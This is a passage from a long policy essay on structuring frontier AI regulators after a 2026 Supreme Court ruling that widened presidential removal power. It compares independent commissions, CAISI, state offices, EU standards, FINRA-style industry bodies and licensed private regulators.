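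If Congress created an AI commission with members protected from removal anyway, the result would likely be worse than if it had never protected them. When the Court has found a removal rule invalid, it has usually struck down that rule and left the agency's powers intact. The president would then control powers that Congress had granted only because it believed no president would control them. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, raised this problem about existing agencies and added that Congress might need enough votes to override a veto to take the powers back.

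Drafters can guard against this with a fallback clause. The statute could provide that if a court strikes down the commissioners' protection, the commission may issue an emergency order only after a judge approves it. Courts generally try to follow such instructions, and this one would have no effect if the protection survived.

The ruling may also affect the people who do the testing. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the ruling's language was "exceptionally broad" and made no exception for civil service protections. *A President Unbound*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, lists those protections among the questions the Court left open. If the Court removed those protections too, a president could fire an evaluator for an unwelcome test result as easily as he or she could fire the agency's head.

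### The exception for the Federal Reserve

The companion case, *Trump v. Cook* (2026), arose when Trump tried in August 2025 to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The Supreme Court voted five to four to let her keep her post while her lawsuit continues. It did not decide whether the allegation is true or whether it would justify dismissal. Summaries of the case differ because the Court settled several legal points in reaching this narrow result.

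The Court did decide that judges may review such a dismissal and that Trump had skipped a required step. A governor must receive some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. A social media post telling Cook to resign did not meet that standard. The majority also set a "substantial threshold" for what counts as cause, which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work.

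The majority also upheld the Federal Reserve's removal protection itself, although the government had not challenged it. It based this on early Congresses' decisions to keep the first two national banks out of the president's control. Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected that the point was outside the case and saw "serious tension" with the FTC ruling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

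Putting the AI regulator inside the Federal Reserve would be legally uncertain, because in a footnote the Supreme Court majority declined to suggest that Congress could give the bank regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy. An AI regulator also has no precedent from the 1790s to support it.

### The democratic case for presidential control

Supporters of the FTC ruling see it as a gain for democracy. Officials at protected agencies could set policy, prosecute companies and judge the cases with "no meaningful check on their power", as Caruso (2026) put it in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*. Roberts argued that when one elected person is responsible for everything the executive does, voters know whom to blame and can vote that person out. He also doubted that protected agencies escape politics, because officials who need not fear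 the president have more reason to please the members of Congress who control their budget. He cited a 2001 article on this point by Elena Kagan, who dissented in the case.

Gorsuch also told the story of William Humphrey, whose dismissal led to the 1935 case. Humphrey was a former congressman with close ties to the timber industry. He seems to have got his FTC seat mainly through loyalty to the Republican Party, so removal protection had in effect shielded a politician rather than an expert.

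Sotomayor replied that stable and impartial administration matters as well as accountability to the president. Presidents always had some control over protected agencies, because they chose the chairs, influenced the budgets and could dismiss members who neglected their work. The FTC's priorities had changed noticeably from one administration to the next. Slaughter warned that presidents could now fire watchdogs and "replace them with lapdogs", according to FedManager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power*.

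Each side is right about a different part of regulating frontier AI. An elected president has a stronger claim than five engineers to decide how much risk of catastrophe the public should accept in return for better medicines, because that is a political question. But whether a model helped testers break into a hospital's network is a question of fact, and the answer should be the same under any president. The democratic argument also depends on voters being able to see what the government did, since nobody can blame the president for ignoring a test result that officials hid.

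### What happened at CAISI

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had none of the usual legal protections against political pressure. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside a Commerce Department laboratory that sets technical standards. No statute fixed its director's term or required it to publish anything. Its first director left in February 2025, soon after Trump returned to office, and in June the Commerce Secretary renamed it, dropping the word "safety".

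In April 2026 the centre's new director lost the job within days of being hired, ABC News reported. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent laboratory has since also served as the centre's acting director. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. In the autumn its staff were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

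Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding. The pause in publication could have an innocent cause, such as the lack of a permanent director to approve reports. But the centre had published evaluations before, including one in September 2025 that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. That report suited the administration, and a similar one about an American company might not. Since no rule required the centre to explain its silence, outsiders can't tell whether it had found nothing, stopped looking or been told to keep quiet.

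The restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 raised the opposite worry, that a government might be too hard on a company it disliked. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to drop certain limits on military use. His administration may have had a good reason for the restrictions, because the models were unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, which counts against the idea that it was acting only out of hostility to Anthropic. But without a written finding to examine, neither Anthropic nor the administration could show whether the decision was fair.

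A bipartisan commission might have reached the same decision. But it would have had to vote, and a member who suspected the motive was revenge could have written a dissent.

### Forms still open to Congress

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, has proposed a new commission despite the ruling. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) describes a five-member body that could investigate developers, require regular reports, write rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders. It leaves open whether the commission should license models. Sunstein would prefer the commission to be independent but thinks Congress probably lacks the power to make it so. He suggests that the president might instead publicly agree to dismiss members only for cause.

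Nobody could enforce that promise, as Sunstein acknowledges, and the next president would not have made it. It would still have some value in the first years, when a new commission is hiring and needs to persuade experts that the job will last. Senators could ask for the promise before confirming the first members. Having five members is useful even if they have no protection from dismissal, because a president who wants to change the result has to dismiss several people in public.

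Congress could make such dismissals less useful. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, which is the minimum number of members who must be present for an agency to act, or requiring more than a bare majority for decisions. Suppose an AI commission has three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needs four votes to act. If the president dismisses the two, the remaining three can't decide anything until the Senate confirms a replacement.

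Whether a quorum rule protects the public depends on what happens when the commission can't act. If a model must stay off the market until the commission approves it, a president who wants a quick release has a strong reason to keep enough members in place. But if models can go on sale unless the commission objects, a president who opposes regulation can prevent it by firing two members. Most of the American drafts take the second approach, so adding a quorum rule to them would help a president who opposes regulation. A commission could be paralyzed for years. The board that hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal had no quorum for more than five years from January 2017, and built up a backlog of more than 3,500 cases.

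The FRONTIER Act would instead put its Under Secretary in the Commerce Department, where both the Secretary and the president could apply pressure. Yet this form leaves more room for removal protection than a commission does. The Under Secretary would be an inferior officer, meaning one who works under a department head. The Court allowed Congress to protect inferior officers in 1886 and 1988, and did not explicitly overrule those cases in June. Before June, however, it had described the exception as covering officers with limited duties and no role in making policy. An Under Secretary who writes rules and licenses verifiers would probably not qualify.

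A chief evaluator who only ran tests and reported the results might qualify as an inferior officer whom Congress could protect from removal. Congress could give that person a fixed term as well, and leave the decision to restrict a model to an official whom the president controls. This would separate factual findings from political judgments. The protection might not last, since the dissenters warned that the majority's reasoning would also apply to inferior officers, and the government's lawyer agreed at the hearing.

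A safer version would move the testers out of the executive branch. The Supreme Court repeated in June that Congress may set up independent bodies to help with its own work, and cited an earlier case that treated powers "of an investigative and informative nature" as an aid to lawmaking. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, is already such a body. Its head serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president.

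An AI testing office set up this way could examine frontier models and publish its findings, but could not order developers to act on them. It might also have trouble getting access to the models. Congress can issue subpoenas, but if the office itself sued a developer that refused to hand over a model, a court might see that as an exercise of executive power. The law could avoid this problem by requiring developers to give access and having the Commerce Department enforce the requirement, but the department might choose not to. Some proposals would instead give the work to a private board whose members the president does not appoint, which shifts the concern from political influence to industry influence.

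### State agencies

The June ruling interprets the part of the federal Constitution that concerns the president, so it does not restrict how states organise their own governments. California's privacy regulator, for example, has a five-member board. The governor appoints two members, and the attorney general, the state Senate's rules committee and the speaker of the lower house appoint one each. Members can be dismissed without cause, but only by whoever appointed them, so a governor who wanted to control the board would need the help of at least one other politician. Congress cannot copy this form, because the Constitution does not let its members appoint the people who run a federal regulator.

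The states have not used this form for frontier AI. New York's AI office and California's Office of Emergency Services both belong to the governor's administration. In both states, however, a separately elected attorney general takes developers to court. A governor who wanted to protect a company could delay the state office's reports but could not easily stop a lawsuit. The attorney general is also a politician, often with hopes of becoming governor, and may favor publicity over reducing risk when choosing cases.

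Neither state's office can order a model off the market, and both face federal pressure. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the FRONTIER Act would override much of what the two states require. A state office is useful as a second regulator that developers must report to, especially while the federal office has no permanent leader, but relying on a state office alone would be risky.

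### Europe's two standards

EU law requires data protection authorities to be much more independent than the office that oversees frontier AI. They must act with "complete independence", a phrase the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted strictly. In 2010 it ruled against Germany because state governments could supervise the authorities that checked private companies. The court held that the mere risk of interference was enough, even without proof that it had happened, because an authority might adjust its decisions in advance to avoid trouble.

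In 2012 the Court ruled against Austria over the independence of its data protection commission. The commission's managing member was a federal official under a superior's supervision, its staff came from the Federal Chancellery, and the chancellor had a right to information about all its work. Two years later the Court ruled against Hungary for ending its data protection commissioner's six-year term early. The government had replaced the commissioner's office with a new authority, but the Court did not accept the reorganisation as an excuse.

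The AI Office would fail the Austrian test because it is part of a Commission department, has Commission staff, and is led by someone who answers to more senior officials and, above them, to a politician. That strict standard comes from rules written specifically for data protection, so it does not apply to the Office. EU case law going back to 1958 limits how much discretion the EU's institutions can give to separate agencies, although a 2014 ruling on the financial markets regulator loosened that limit.

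One advantage of the Commission is that its members may not take instructions from any national government, so no prime minister can tell the AI Office to spare a local company. But the Commission also negotiates trade agreements, and an American president who dislikes a fine on an American developer can threaten tariffs. In September 2025, according to press reports, the Commission postponed a fine on Google after its trade commissioner objected. It announced the €2.95 billion fine a few days later, but a decision to withdraw a dangerous model might be too urgent for even that short a delay.

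The EU could reduce this risk without creating a new agency. It could give the head of the AI Office a fixed term, bar commissioners from giving instructions on individual models, and require the office to publish its technical opinion before the Commission decides.

### Does legal independence work in practice?

Politicians can ignore a regulator's legal independence, so Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop tested whether it makes a difference in practice. *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013) compared regulators in different countries and sectors, and found that those with stronger legal protection were more independent. They scored each agency's legal independence and used turnover among its heads as a sign of its independence in practice, since politicians who control an agency tend to replace its leaders.

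Turnover is an imperfect measure of independence, because a head who does whatever the minister wants may keep the job for years. Countries where politicians already respect regulators may also be more likely to pass protective laws, in which case low turnover could result from that respect rather than from the laws.

Politicians can also respond to an agency's legal independence by appointing allies to run it. Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik studied more than 700 senior appointments at over 100 regulators in 16 western European countries between 1996 and 2013. The more legal independence an agency had, the more likely its top jobs were to go to people with ties to a governing party. A government that can't dismiss an agency's head has more reason to choose an ally in the first place. Removal protection therefore needs to come with rules on appointments, such as required technical experience or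 a shortlist that someone other than the government draws up.

Legal independence may improve a regulator's decisions rather than protect bad ones. *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (Koop and Hanretty, 2018) examined competition authorities, which review mergers and break up cartels, in about 30 OECD countries. It measured quality by ratings from a trade journal that surveys lawyers, economists and others who deal with the authorities. Authorities with more legal independence received better ratings. Legal duties of accountability had no consistent effect, so the study does not support the fear that reporting to a legislature makes a regulator worse.

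The people who gave those ratings often represent companies, and may value a predictable authority more than one that protects consumers well. Competition authorities also apply settled legal tests, while a frontier AI regulator would have to invent many of its own. Still, the studies together give a drafter good reason to write independence into law wherever the constitution allows it. They are less helpful to Congress because they score several legal features together, so they do not show how much the other features help once removal protection is gone.

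### Substitutes for removal protection

Congress can still make political interference slow and visible, for example by requiring the president to explain a dismissal. US law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and misconduct inside a department. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once without doing so. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, because he could send the notice and dismiss them again a month later.

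A duty to give reasons is therefore weak against a president who does not mind the criticism. It may also be open to constitutional challenge after the June ruling, at least if it delays the dismissal. A safer version would let the president dismiss the head of the AI regulator at once but require the president to send Congress written reasons within a week. Senators could then at least ask about those reasons when they considered the replacement.

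The choice of a temporary successor matters as much as the dismissal, because a president who can install an aide for months while the post is vacant gains immediate control by firing the head. The statute could name the most senior career evaluator as acting head and set a deadline for nominating a permanent one. It would have to state clearly that this rule replaces the general law on vacancies. When the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau left in 2017, Trump used the general law to install his budget director, although the bureau's statute provided for its deputy to take over.

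Congress could also require the regulator to keep a public log of contacts with the White House about particular models. A president may have good reasons to call, for example if intelligence agencies learn that a foreign government is trying to steal a model. The log could leave out secret details and still record the date, the people involved and the model they discussed. Calls about general policy would not need an entry.

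The most useful substitute for limits on dismissal is a duty to publish findings. The evaluators would sign a report on each model they tested, and the regulator would have to release it within a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, without any details that would help an attacker. The agency's head could disagree in a separate document but could not edit the report. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules that Congress sets for how agencies carry out their work, so this duty should survive a court challenge more easily than limits on dismissal would. If CAISI had been under this duty, its silence in 2026 would have broken the law.

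American drug regulation gives a rough idea of what to expect from publishing expert objections. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although its outside advisers had overwhelmingly rejected the evidence that it worked. The agency also published its own statisticians' objections to the approval. The drug still went on sale, but doctors and insurers could read the objections. Medicare paid for it only for patients in clinical trials, and the manufacturer discontinued it in 2024.

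Hospitals and banks could act on a published report about a frontier model in the same way, by refusing to connect the model to their systems. The report would have to come out before the model's release or soon after, because a report published six months later may describe a model that nobody uses any more. A president could still dismiss the chief evaluator afterwards, but could not withdraw a report that the hospitals had already read.

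## Using an industry-funded body under government supervision

A self-regulatory organisation is a private body, run wholly or partly by an industry, that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision. This older form of regulation has become more attractive because a president can now dismiss the heads of almost all federal agencies, but not the board of a private company. Congress has used it for securities brokers, futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing, and several 2026 proposals would use it for frontier AI. Such a body can offer higher salaries than the civil service can because the industry funds it, but the danger is that the companies end up regulating themselves.

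### How FINRA regulates brokers

Most of the proposals copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit corporation that regulates US firms that buy and sell securities for the public. Federal law requires nearly all of these firms to join. In April 2026 FINRA had 156 large members and 2,847 small ones, according to its *Election Notice* (2026). Members fund FINRA through fees based mainly on their revenue, staff numbers and how much they trade.

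Industry governors hold ten seats on FINRA's board. Member firms elect seven of them: three from small firms, one from a mid-size firm and three from large firms. Each firm votes only for candidates from its own size class. The board appoints the other three and the public governors, who come from outside the industry.

FINRA's staff draft its rules. Once the board approves a rule, FINRA files it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency in charge of the securities markets. The SEC publishes the proposal for comment and then approves or rejects it. If the SEC misses its legal deadline, the rule takes effect as if the SEC had approved it. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete them.

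FINRA's examiners inspect every firm at least once every four years, and the riskier ones more often. If they find that a firm ignored a salesman who was putting pensioners' savings into risky funds, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel the firm for failing to supervise its staff. An expelled firm can no longer deal with the public. A firm that disputes the charge gets a hearing before a FINRA panel. It can then appeal to a FINRA appeals council, to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

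Congress gave the SEC more power to review and change the private bodies' rules in 1975, after those bodies had left gaps in their work, according to the Cato Institute (2026). Some scholars think FINRA has since become so much like a government agency that it has lost the benefits of a private body, according to *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026). An AI body could likewise start out fast and expert, then slow down as Congress added controls after each failure.

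### How the idea reached the White House

The idea of a FINRA for AI spread within a few months, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who has worked in the White House budget office, proposed it in April. In June, Google published a framework with the same structure and called it a FARO.

On 14 July Demis Hassabis published an essay proposing his own version of such a body. A board of independent technical experts would review models, and the body would work with government agencies and national laboratories on tests for cyberattack and biological risks. Developers would submit each model up to 30 days before release, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. Submission would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing the model in the United States. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised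 the plan. Their support makes cooperation more likely, but it is also a reason to look closely at who would control the board, because companies rarely welcome a regulator they expect to be harsh.

Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. AI companies would help set the standards, as would Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). It was unclear what tests the regulator would require, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do. The SEC has more experience supervising private regulators than any other agency, but Thomas points out that it lacks the technical experts and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

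The Trump administration drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for frontier AI. By August the order had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The following month Trump asked the companies for a voluntary pact.

An executive order could not have created a full equivalent of FINRA, because only Congress can require developers to join and to follow the rules. Thomas suggests that, in the meantime, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement that protects developers from antitrust lawsuits when they coordinate on safety. Federal departments could then buy AI only from companies that follow the agreed standards.

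### Thomas's design

Thomas's proposal is more detailed than the others. Every company with a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations would have to follow the body's rules, but foreign companies could not vote or sit on its board. The supervising agency would grow out of CAISI's testing work. It would stay in the Commerce Department but move out of the laboratory that sets technical standards.

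American developers would elect the industry governors. Independent governors, with no significant business ties to any developer, would outnumber them by two or three. All governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

With about five developers, the voting rules matter a lot. If the industry has three seats and each company votes separately on each one, three companies voting together can fill all three. Such blocs are plausible, since Google already owns part of Anthropic. If each company instead had a single vote, and the seats went to the three candidates with the most votes, the other two companies could still elect someone.

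Thomas would also require a new independent governor to win majorities among both the industry governors and the existing independent ones, to make sure that the industry respects the appointee. This could undo much of the protection that an independent majority offers. On a board of five independent governors and three from industry, two industry governors could block any candidate. After several years, the industry governors would have approved every independent governor. They could also keep independent seats empty. Two vacancies would tie the board, and three would give the industry a majority. It would be safer to let industry governors comment on candidates but not veto them.

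The supervisor would have to approve every rule. It could ask the body for a rule on a particular subject by a legal deadline, and write the rule itself if the response was late or inadequate. Thomas argues that without that threat, the body's best strategy would be to write only the minimum the law requires.

The electricity grid shows why a supervisor needs such a power. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the grid's self-regulatory organisation, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, to propose a standard but cannot impose one of its own. After a cold spell caused blackouts in Texas in February 2011, the corporation issued voluntary guidance on preparing power plants for winter. The commission did not approve mandatory standards until August 2021, six months after a worse storm had killed at least 246 people in Texas. The commission is partly to blame for the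 delay, because it could have ordered the corporation to propose one years earlier.

A president who controls the supervisor could also use this power to impose a political rule. Thomas would therefore limit the supervisor's changes to subjects listed in the statute, and require public comment, written reasons and court review.

The industry body and its government supervisor would share enforcement. The body's examiners would audit how developers choose data, train models and monitor them after release. A model would have to pass safety tests before anyone used it, including the developer's own staff. The body would impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, and leave suspensions and large fines mostly to the supervisor. If the body neglected to enforce the rules, the supervisor could punish it and act against the developer directly.

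Thomas acknowledges that Congress could give an ordinary agency the same advantages, including industry funding, high salaries and faster procedures. He replies that Congress has never done so, but has repeatedly given them to self-regulatory organisations. This record is good evidence of what Congress will find easy, but it does not show that a private body would regulate better than an agency with the same money and staff.

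### How much public power a private body may hold

The Constitution limits how much power Congress can give to a private body. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives fix wages and hours for the rest of their industry. Four years later it upheld a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, because a government commission decided whether to adopt them. Private bodies may therefore help the government regulate, as long as the government has the final say.

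Courts disagree about what it takes for a government agency to have the final say over an industry body. In 2023 FINRA tried to expel a Utah brokerage, Alpine Securities, through a fast-track procedure. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it, and Alpine would probably have gone out of business while waiting for the review. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that this was probably unconstitutional. It barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out, but let FINRA's disciplinary case continue.

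In 2020 Congress gave a private authority power over doping and track safety in horse racing, under FTC supervision. An appeals court in New Orleans struck the law down in 2022 because the FTC could not change the authority's rules. Congress then gave the FTC that power, and appeals courts in Cincinnati and St. Louis upheld the amended law. In 2024 the New Orleans court accepted the amended law's provisions on rules but rejected those on enforcement, because the authority could investigate and punish people before the FTC became involved. In June 2025 the Supreme Court sent the dispute back to the lower courts, just after it had upheld a scheme in which a private company helped run a telephone subsidy fund but a federal agency made the decisions.

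An AI law could avoid most of this uncertainty by letting the supervisor change any rule and review any serious penalty before it takes effect. Only the supervisor should be able to order a model off the market immediately, since a developer that lost its main product on the industry body's order could make the same argument as Alpine.

Too much government control creates the opposite problem. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress set up a board to regulate auditors and declared it a private non-profit corporation. But the SEC appointed the board's members, and in a 2010 case everyone agreed that the board counted as part of the government under the Constitution. The Supreme Court then struck down the rule that protected its members from dismissal. Under Thomas's proposal, the law might name the AI body's first independent governors, and the supervisor could veto later ones. Both features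 would help a president argue that the AI body is a government agency and that its governors can be fired.

Even if that argument failed, the president could replace the head of the supervising agency with someone who rejected the body's rules or cut its budget. The president could therefore influence a private board's decisions more easily than remove its members.

### Does a public majority prevent capture?

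FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), both ran the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. These dealers quoted one price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it, and kept the difference. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, published evidence that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks almost never used odd eighths. The gap between the two prices was therefore usually at least 25 cents, when it could have been 12.5. The extra 12.5 cents cost an investor who bought and later sold 1,000 shares $125.

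In August 1996 the SEC found that the NASD had not properly investigated the dealers or enforced some of its rules against them, and that the dealers had undue influence over its regulatory work. The SEC's order imposed 14 requirements, including substantial board representation for people from outside the industry.

Thomas expects developers to want their rivals closely examined, which would push the body to enforce its rules. The Nasdaq dealers were also rivals, but they all gained from a wider gap between buying and selling prices. In the same way, five developers could all prefer an easy test of whether a model deceives its users. Christie and Schultz found the dealers' pricing pattern in recorded price data, but no comparable record exists of what happens inside a developer's laboratory.

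In November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let the industry have more seats than the public on its board, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The new board would have 13 to 20 members.

| Seats | Present board | Smallest new board | Largest new board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Public | 11 to 14 | 5 | 9 |
| Chief executive | 1 | 1 | 1 |

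FINRA mainly argues that circumstances have changed. The NASD gave up Nasdaq in 2006, so FINRA no longer runs the market whose dealers had influenced it. FINRA adds that professional staff make its enforcement decisions, that the SEC and internal auditors still oversee it, and that a smaller board with more industry members would be more efficient and better informed. The audit committee would keep its public majority.

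The sale of Nasdaq removed a serious conflict of interest, but the proposal would also allow an industry majority on the committee that nominates governors. The board appoints its public governors from that committee's candidates, so the industry could choose the people who are supposed to keep it in check.

FINRA can make this request because no act of Congress requires its public majority. The securities laws require only that members have fair representation and that at least one director represent investors and the companies that issue securities. An AI statute should itself require an independent majority on both the board and the nominating committee. Otherwise, officials whom the president can dismiss could approve the removal of a safeguard adopted after a scandal.

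FINRA's board has a public majority, but its chair, Scott Curtis, is the chief operating officer of the brokerage firm Raymond James. *FINRA reelects Curtis as chair, adds small-firm voice in Gettenberg* (Randall, 2026) reports that FINRA re-elected him in July. This shows how much a board can rely on the members who know the business best, though it doesn't show that Curtis favours the industry.

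A non-industry majority on its board also did not help the NASD stop one of the largest frauds of the period. Between 2003 and 2005, its staff received credible information from at least five sources that Stanford Group, a Texas brokerage, might be selling fraudulent certificates of deposit. A review commissioned by FINRA later found that FINRA had missed several chances to investigate. The fraud collapsed in 2009 with losses of about $7 billion. The SEC did no better, even though its examiners had suspected Stanford since 1997, so the case is not evidence that private regulators are worse than public ones. But a board can act only on what its staff tell it, so five independent governors of an AI body would be of little use if nobody gave them the test results that worried the examiners.

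The Council on Foreign Relations article describes a slower danger, "composition drift". Public members' interests can change over the years, and a board may move away from public priorities without anyone breaking a rule. For example, a governor might join as a retired professor and three years later advise an investment fund that owns shares in a developer. FINRA's board can end a governor's term if the governor no longer qualifies for their category of seat. An AI body would need yearly disclosures to enforce such a rule.

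### Who should pay to define "safe"?

The same article compares industry-funded testing to credit ratings. Companies that sell bonds pay agencies to rate those bonds, which gives the agencies a reason to be generous. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, and the collapse of such securities helped cause the 2008 financial crisis.

The proposal would separate writing safety specifications from testing, and both from the computers and software they need. No money from AI companies could pay for the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean, but the companies could pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium.

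This division is sensible because the specifications are likely to cost less than the testing. A few dozen scientists could decide how much help with a dangerous virus a model may give before it fails a test, but running that test on a frontier model takes a lot of computing power. The equipment would still need public oversight. For example, if the shared software can only run a model for an hour, no test will show what the model does when it works alone for a week.

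Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official now at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, would limit the private body's role further. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* (2026), he argues that self-regulatory organisations could be part of AI regulation but never all of it. He worries that the system could benefit a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. For instance, the five largest developers might agree on a testing process that costs $50 million per model, which they could easily afford but a new competitor might not. The rule would still look like a commitment to safety.

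An industry-funded body still has a useful role despite these objections. It could develop and run tests, and its examiners could visit developers far more often than a small government office could. The government should decide how much risk the public accepts and keep the power to stop a release.

The body would also need strong protection against spies because it would see unreleased models from every major American developer. The Council on Foreign Relations paper predicts that the body would become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. The paper also argues that European and Asian allies would be unlikely to accept an American body funded by American companies as a judge of international standards.

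### Letting private regulators compete

A self-regulatory organisation is usually a monopoly. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, proposes a market of private regulators instead. The government would set the required result, for example that a model must not make it easier to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. It would license several private regulators, each with its own tests and requirements, and every developer would have to hire one. A regulator whose methods did not achieve the result could lose its licence. Hadfield argues that companies will invest in better ways to test frontier models if they can profit from doing so.

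Developers would have reason to hire the most lenient regulator. Hadfield accepts that private regulators would want to attract customers, but points out that a regulator without a licence has none. She also expects well-funded private experts to be harder to fool than officials on a tight budget, and concludes that capture would probably be no more likely than with a public regulator.

Hadfield's argument depends on the government noticing when a regulator fails. It could compare accident rates for driverless cars, but biological attacks are so rare that a careless regulator and a careful one could have identical records for many years. The small number of AI developers also increases the pressure on regulators to keep each customer. If three private regulators shared five customers, a regulator that lost one could lose half or all of its business. Hadfield recognises that each field needs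 enough customers to support competition, and frontier AI may not have them.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. A government commission would license private regulators, which would certify developers and audit them every year. In return, a certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm others cause by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

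Ball would discourage developers from choosing lenient regulators by tying their legal protection to their regulator's licence. If the commission revokes the licence, every developer that the regulator certified loses its protection. Suppose two developers choose the most lenient regulator, and one releases a model that causes a disaster. The other could lose its protection too, so both have a reason to choose a stricter regulator from the start.

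The threat of revoking a regulator's licence works only if developers believe the commission would carry it out. If one regulator had certified three of the five developers, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits, and officials might settle for a warning. Credit-rating agencies also need a government licence to have their ratings officially recognised, and the SEC did not revoke the licence of any of the three largest after the financial crisis. In 2015 it barred Standard & Poor's from rating one type of mortgage security for a year. A mistaken certificate under Ball's scheme would also leave many victims unable to sue the developer.

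The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers could face similar pressure if developers were free to choose among them. The government could instead assign a verifier to each developer. That would remove most of the reward for leniency, but also much of the competition that Hadfield relies on to produce better methods.

The government could keep the competition and check the private regulators' work itself. For instance, its scientists could secretly train a model to have a dangerous ability, give it to each regulator to examine, and then publish how each regulator did. A regulator that missed the ability could lose its licence before anyone was hurt. The government would need its own laboratory to build such a model, with staff at least as skilled as the people they were checking.

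## Making decisions open to democratic challenge

Most people who would suffer from an AI regulator's mistake will never vote for its leaders, whether the regulator is a government agency or an industry body. They may still have reason to accept its decisions if they can challenge the bad ones. Governments have developed at least seven ways for people to do this, but developers can use most of them more easily than anyone else.

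### Can an unelected body have authority?

One view is that only elections give anyone the right to govern. The political philosopher Philip Pettit does not share this view, but his *The what, the why and the how of democracy* (2025) describes a consensus among political scientists that democracy is just "a system in which rulers are selected by competitive elections". If this view is right, an AI regulator has authority only as far as elected politicians control it, and a hospital that objects to the release of a dangerous model should write to its elected representative.

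Pettit's main reply is that politicians want to be re-elected, so they should not decide matters that affect their own chances. For this reason many countries let independent commissions draw electoral boundaries. A minister who wants a popular model released before an election has the same conflict of interest.

Pettit (2004) argues in *Depoliticizing Democracy* that democracy has to prevent two kinds of mistake. A government may fail to do something the public has good reason to want, and elections help prevent this because candidates compete to propose such policies. A government may also do something that serves only a majority faction or a few well-connected insiders. Elections protect poorly against this, so people also need a way to challenge particular decisions, with some prospect of success, before someone other than the officials who made them.

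Pettit compares citizens to newspaper editors, who influence even the articles they don't change because writers know what the editors would reject. Similarly, if hospitals could get an approval overturned, evaluators would test more carefully even in years when no hospital appealed.

The people who bring challenges are not elected either, and a pressure group with good lawyers might block a model that most voters want. Pettit answers that a challenge must rest on reasons the whole community accepts as relevant, and that parliament keeps ultimate control. This works well when the complaint is that the regulator botched a test, but less well when people agree on what matters and disagree about how much risk is worth taking. Pettit would settle many such disagreements by an agreed procedure, such as a vote of elected representatives. For AI, this suggests that the legislature should set the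 acceptable level of risk, and challengers should be able to argue that the regulator did not apply it properly.

The French historian Pierre Rosanvallon bases the authority of unelected bodies on impartiality. His *Democracy as Impartiality* (2010) points out that rules can make an agency independent but cannot make it impartial. The agency has to prove its impartiality repeatedly, by following fair procedures in public, getting good results and reviewing its own conduct. A good reputation makes later decisions easier to defend, but an agency can lose it quickly. France abolished its broadcasting regulator in 1989 after three years of controversy and a scandal.

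Rosanvallon also thinks an agency can be independent only if its members are safe from dismissal. Congress can no longer give the heads of most agencies that protection, so an American AI regulator would depend even more on fair and visible procedures.

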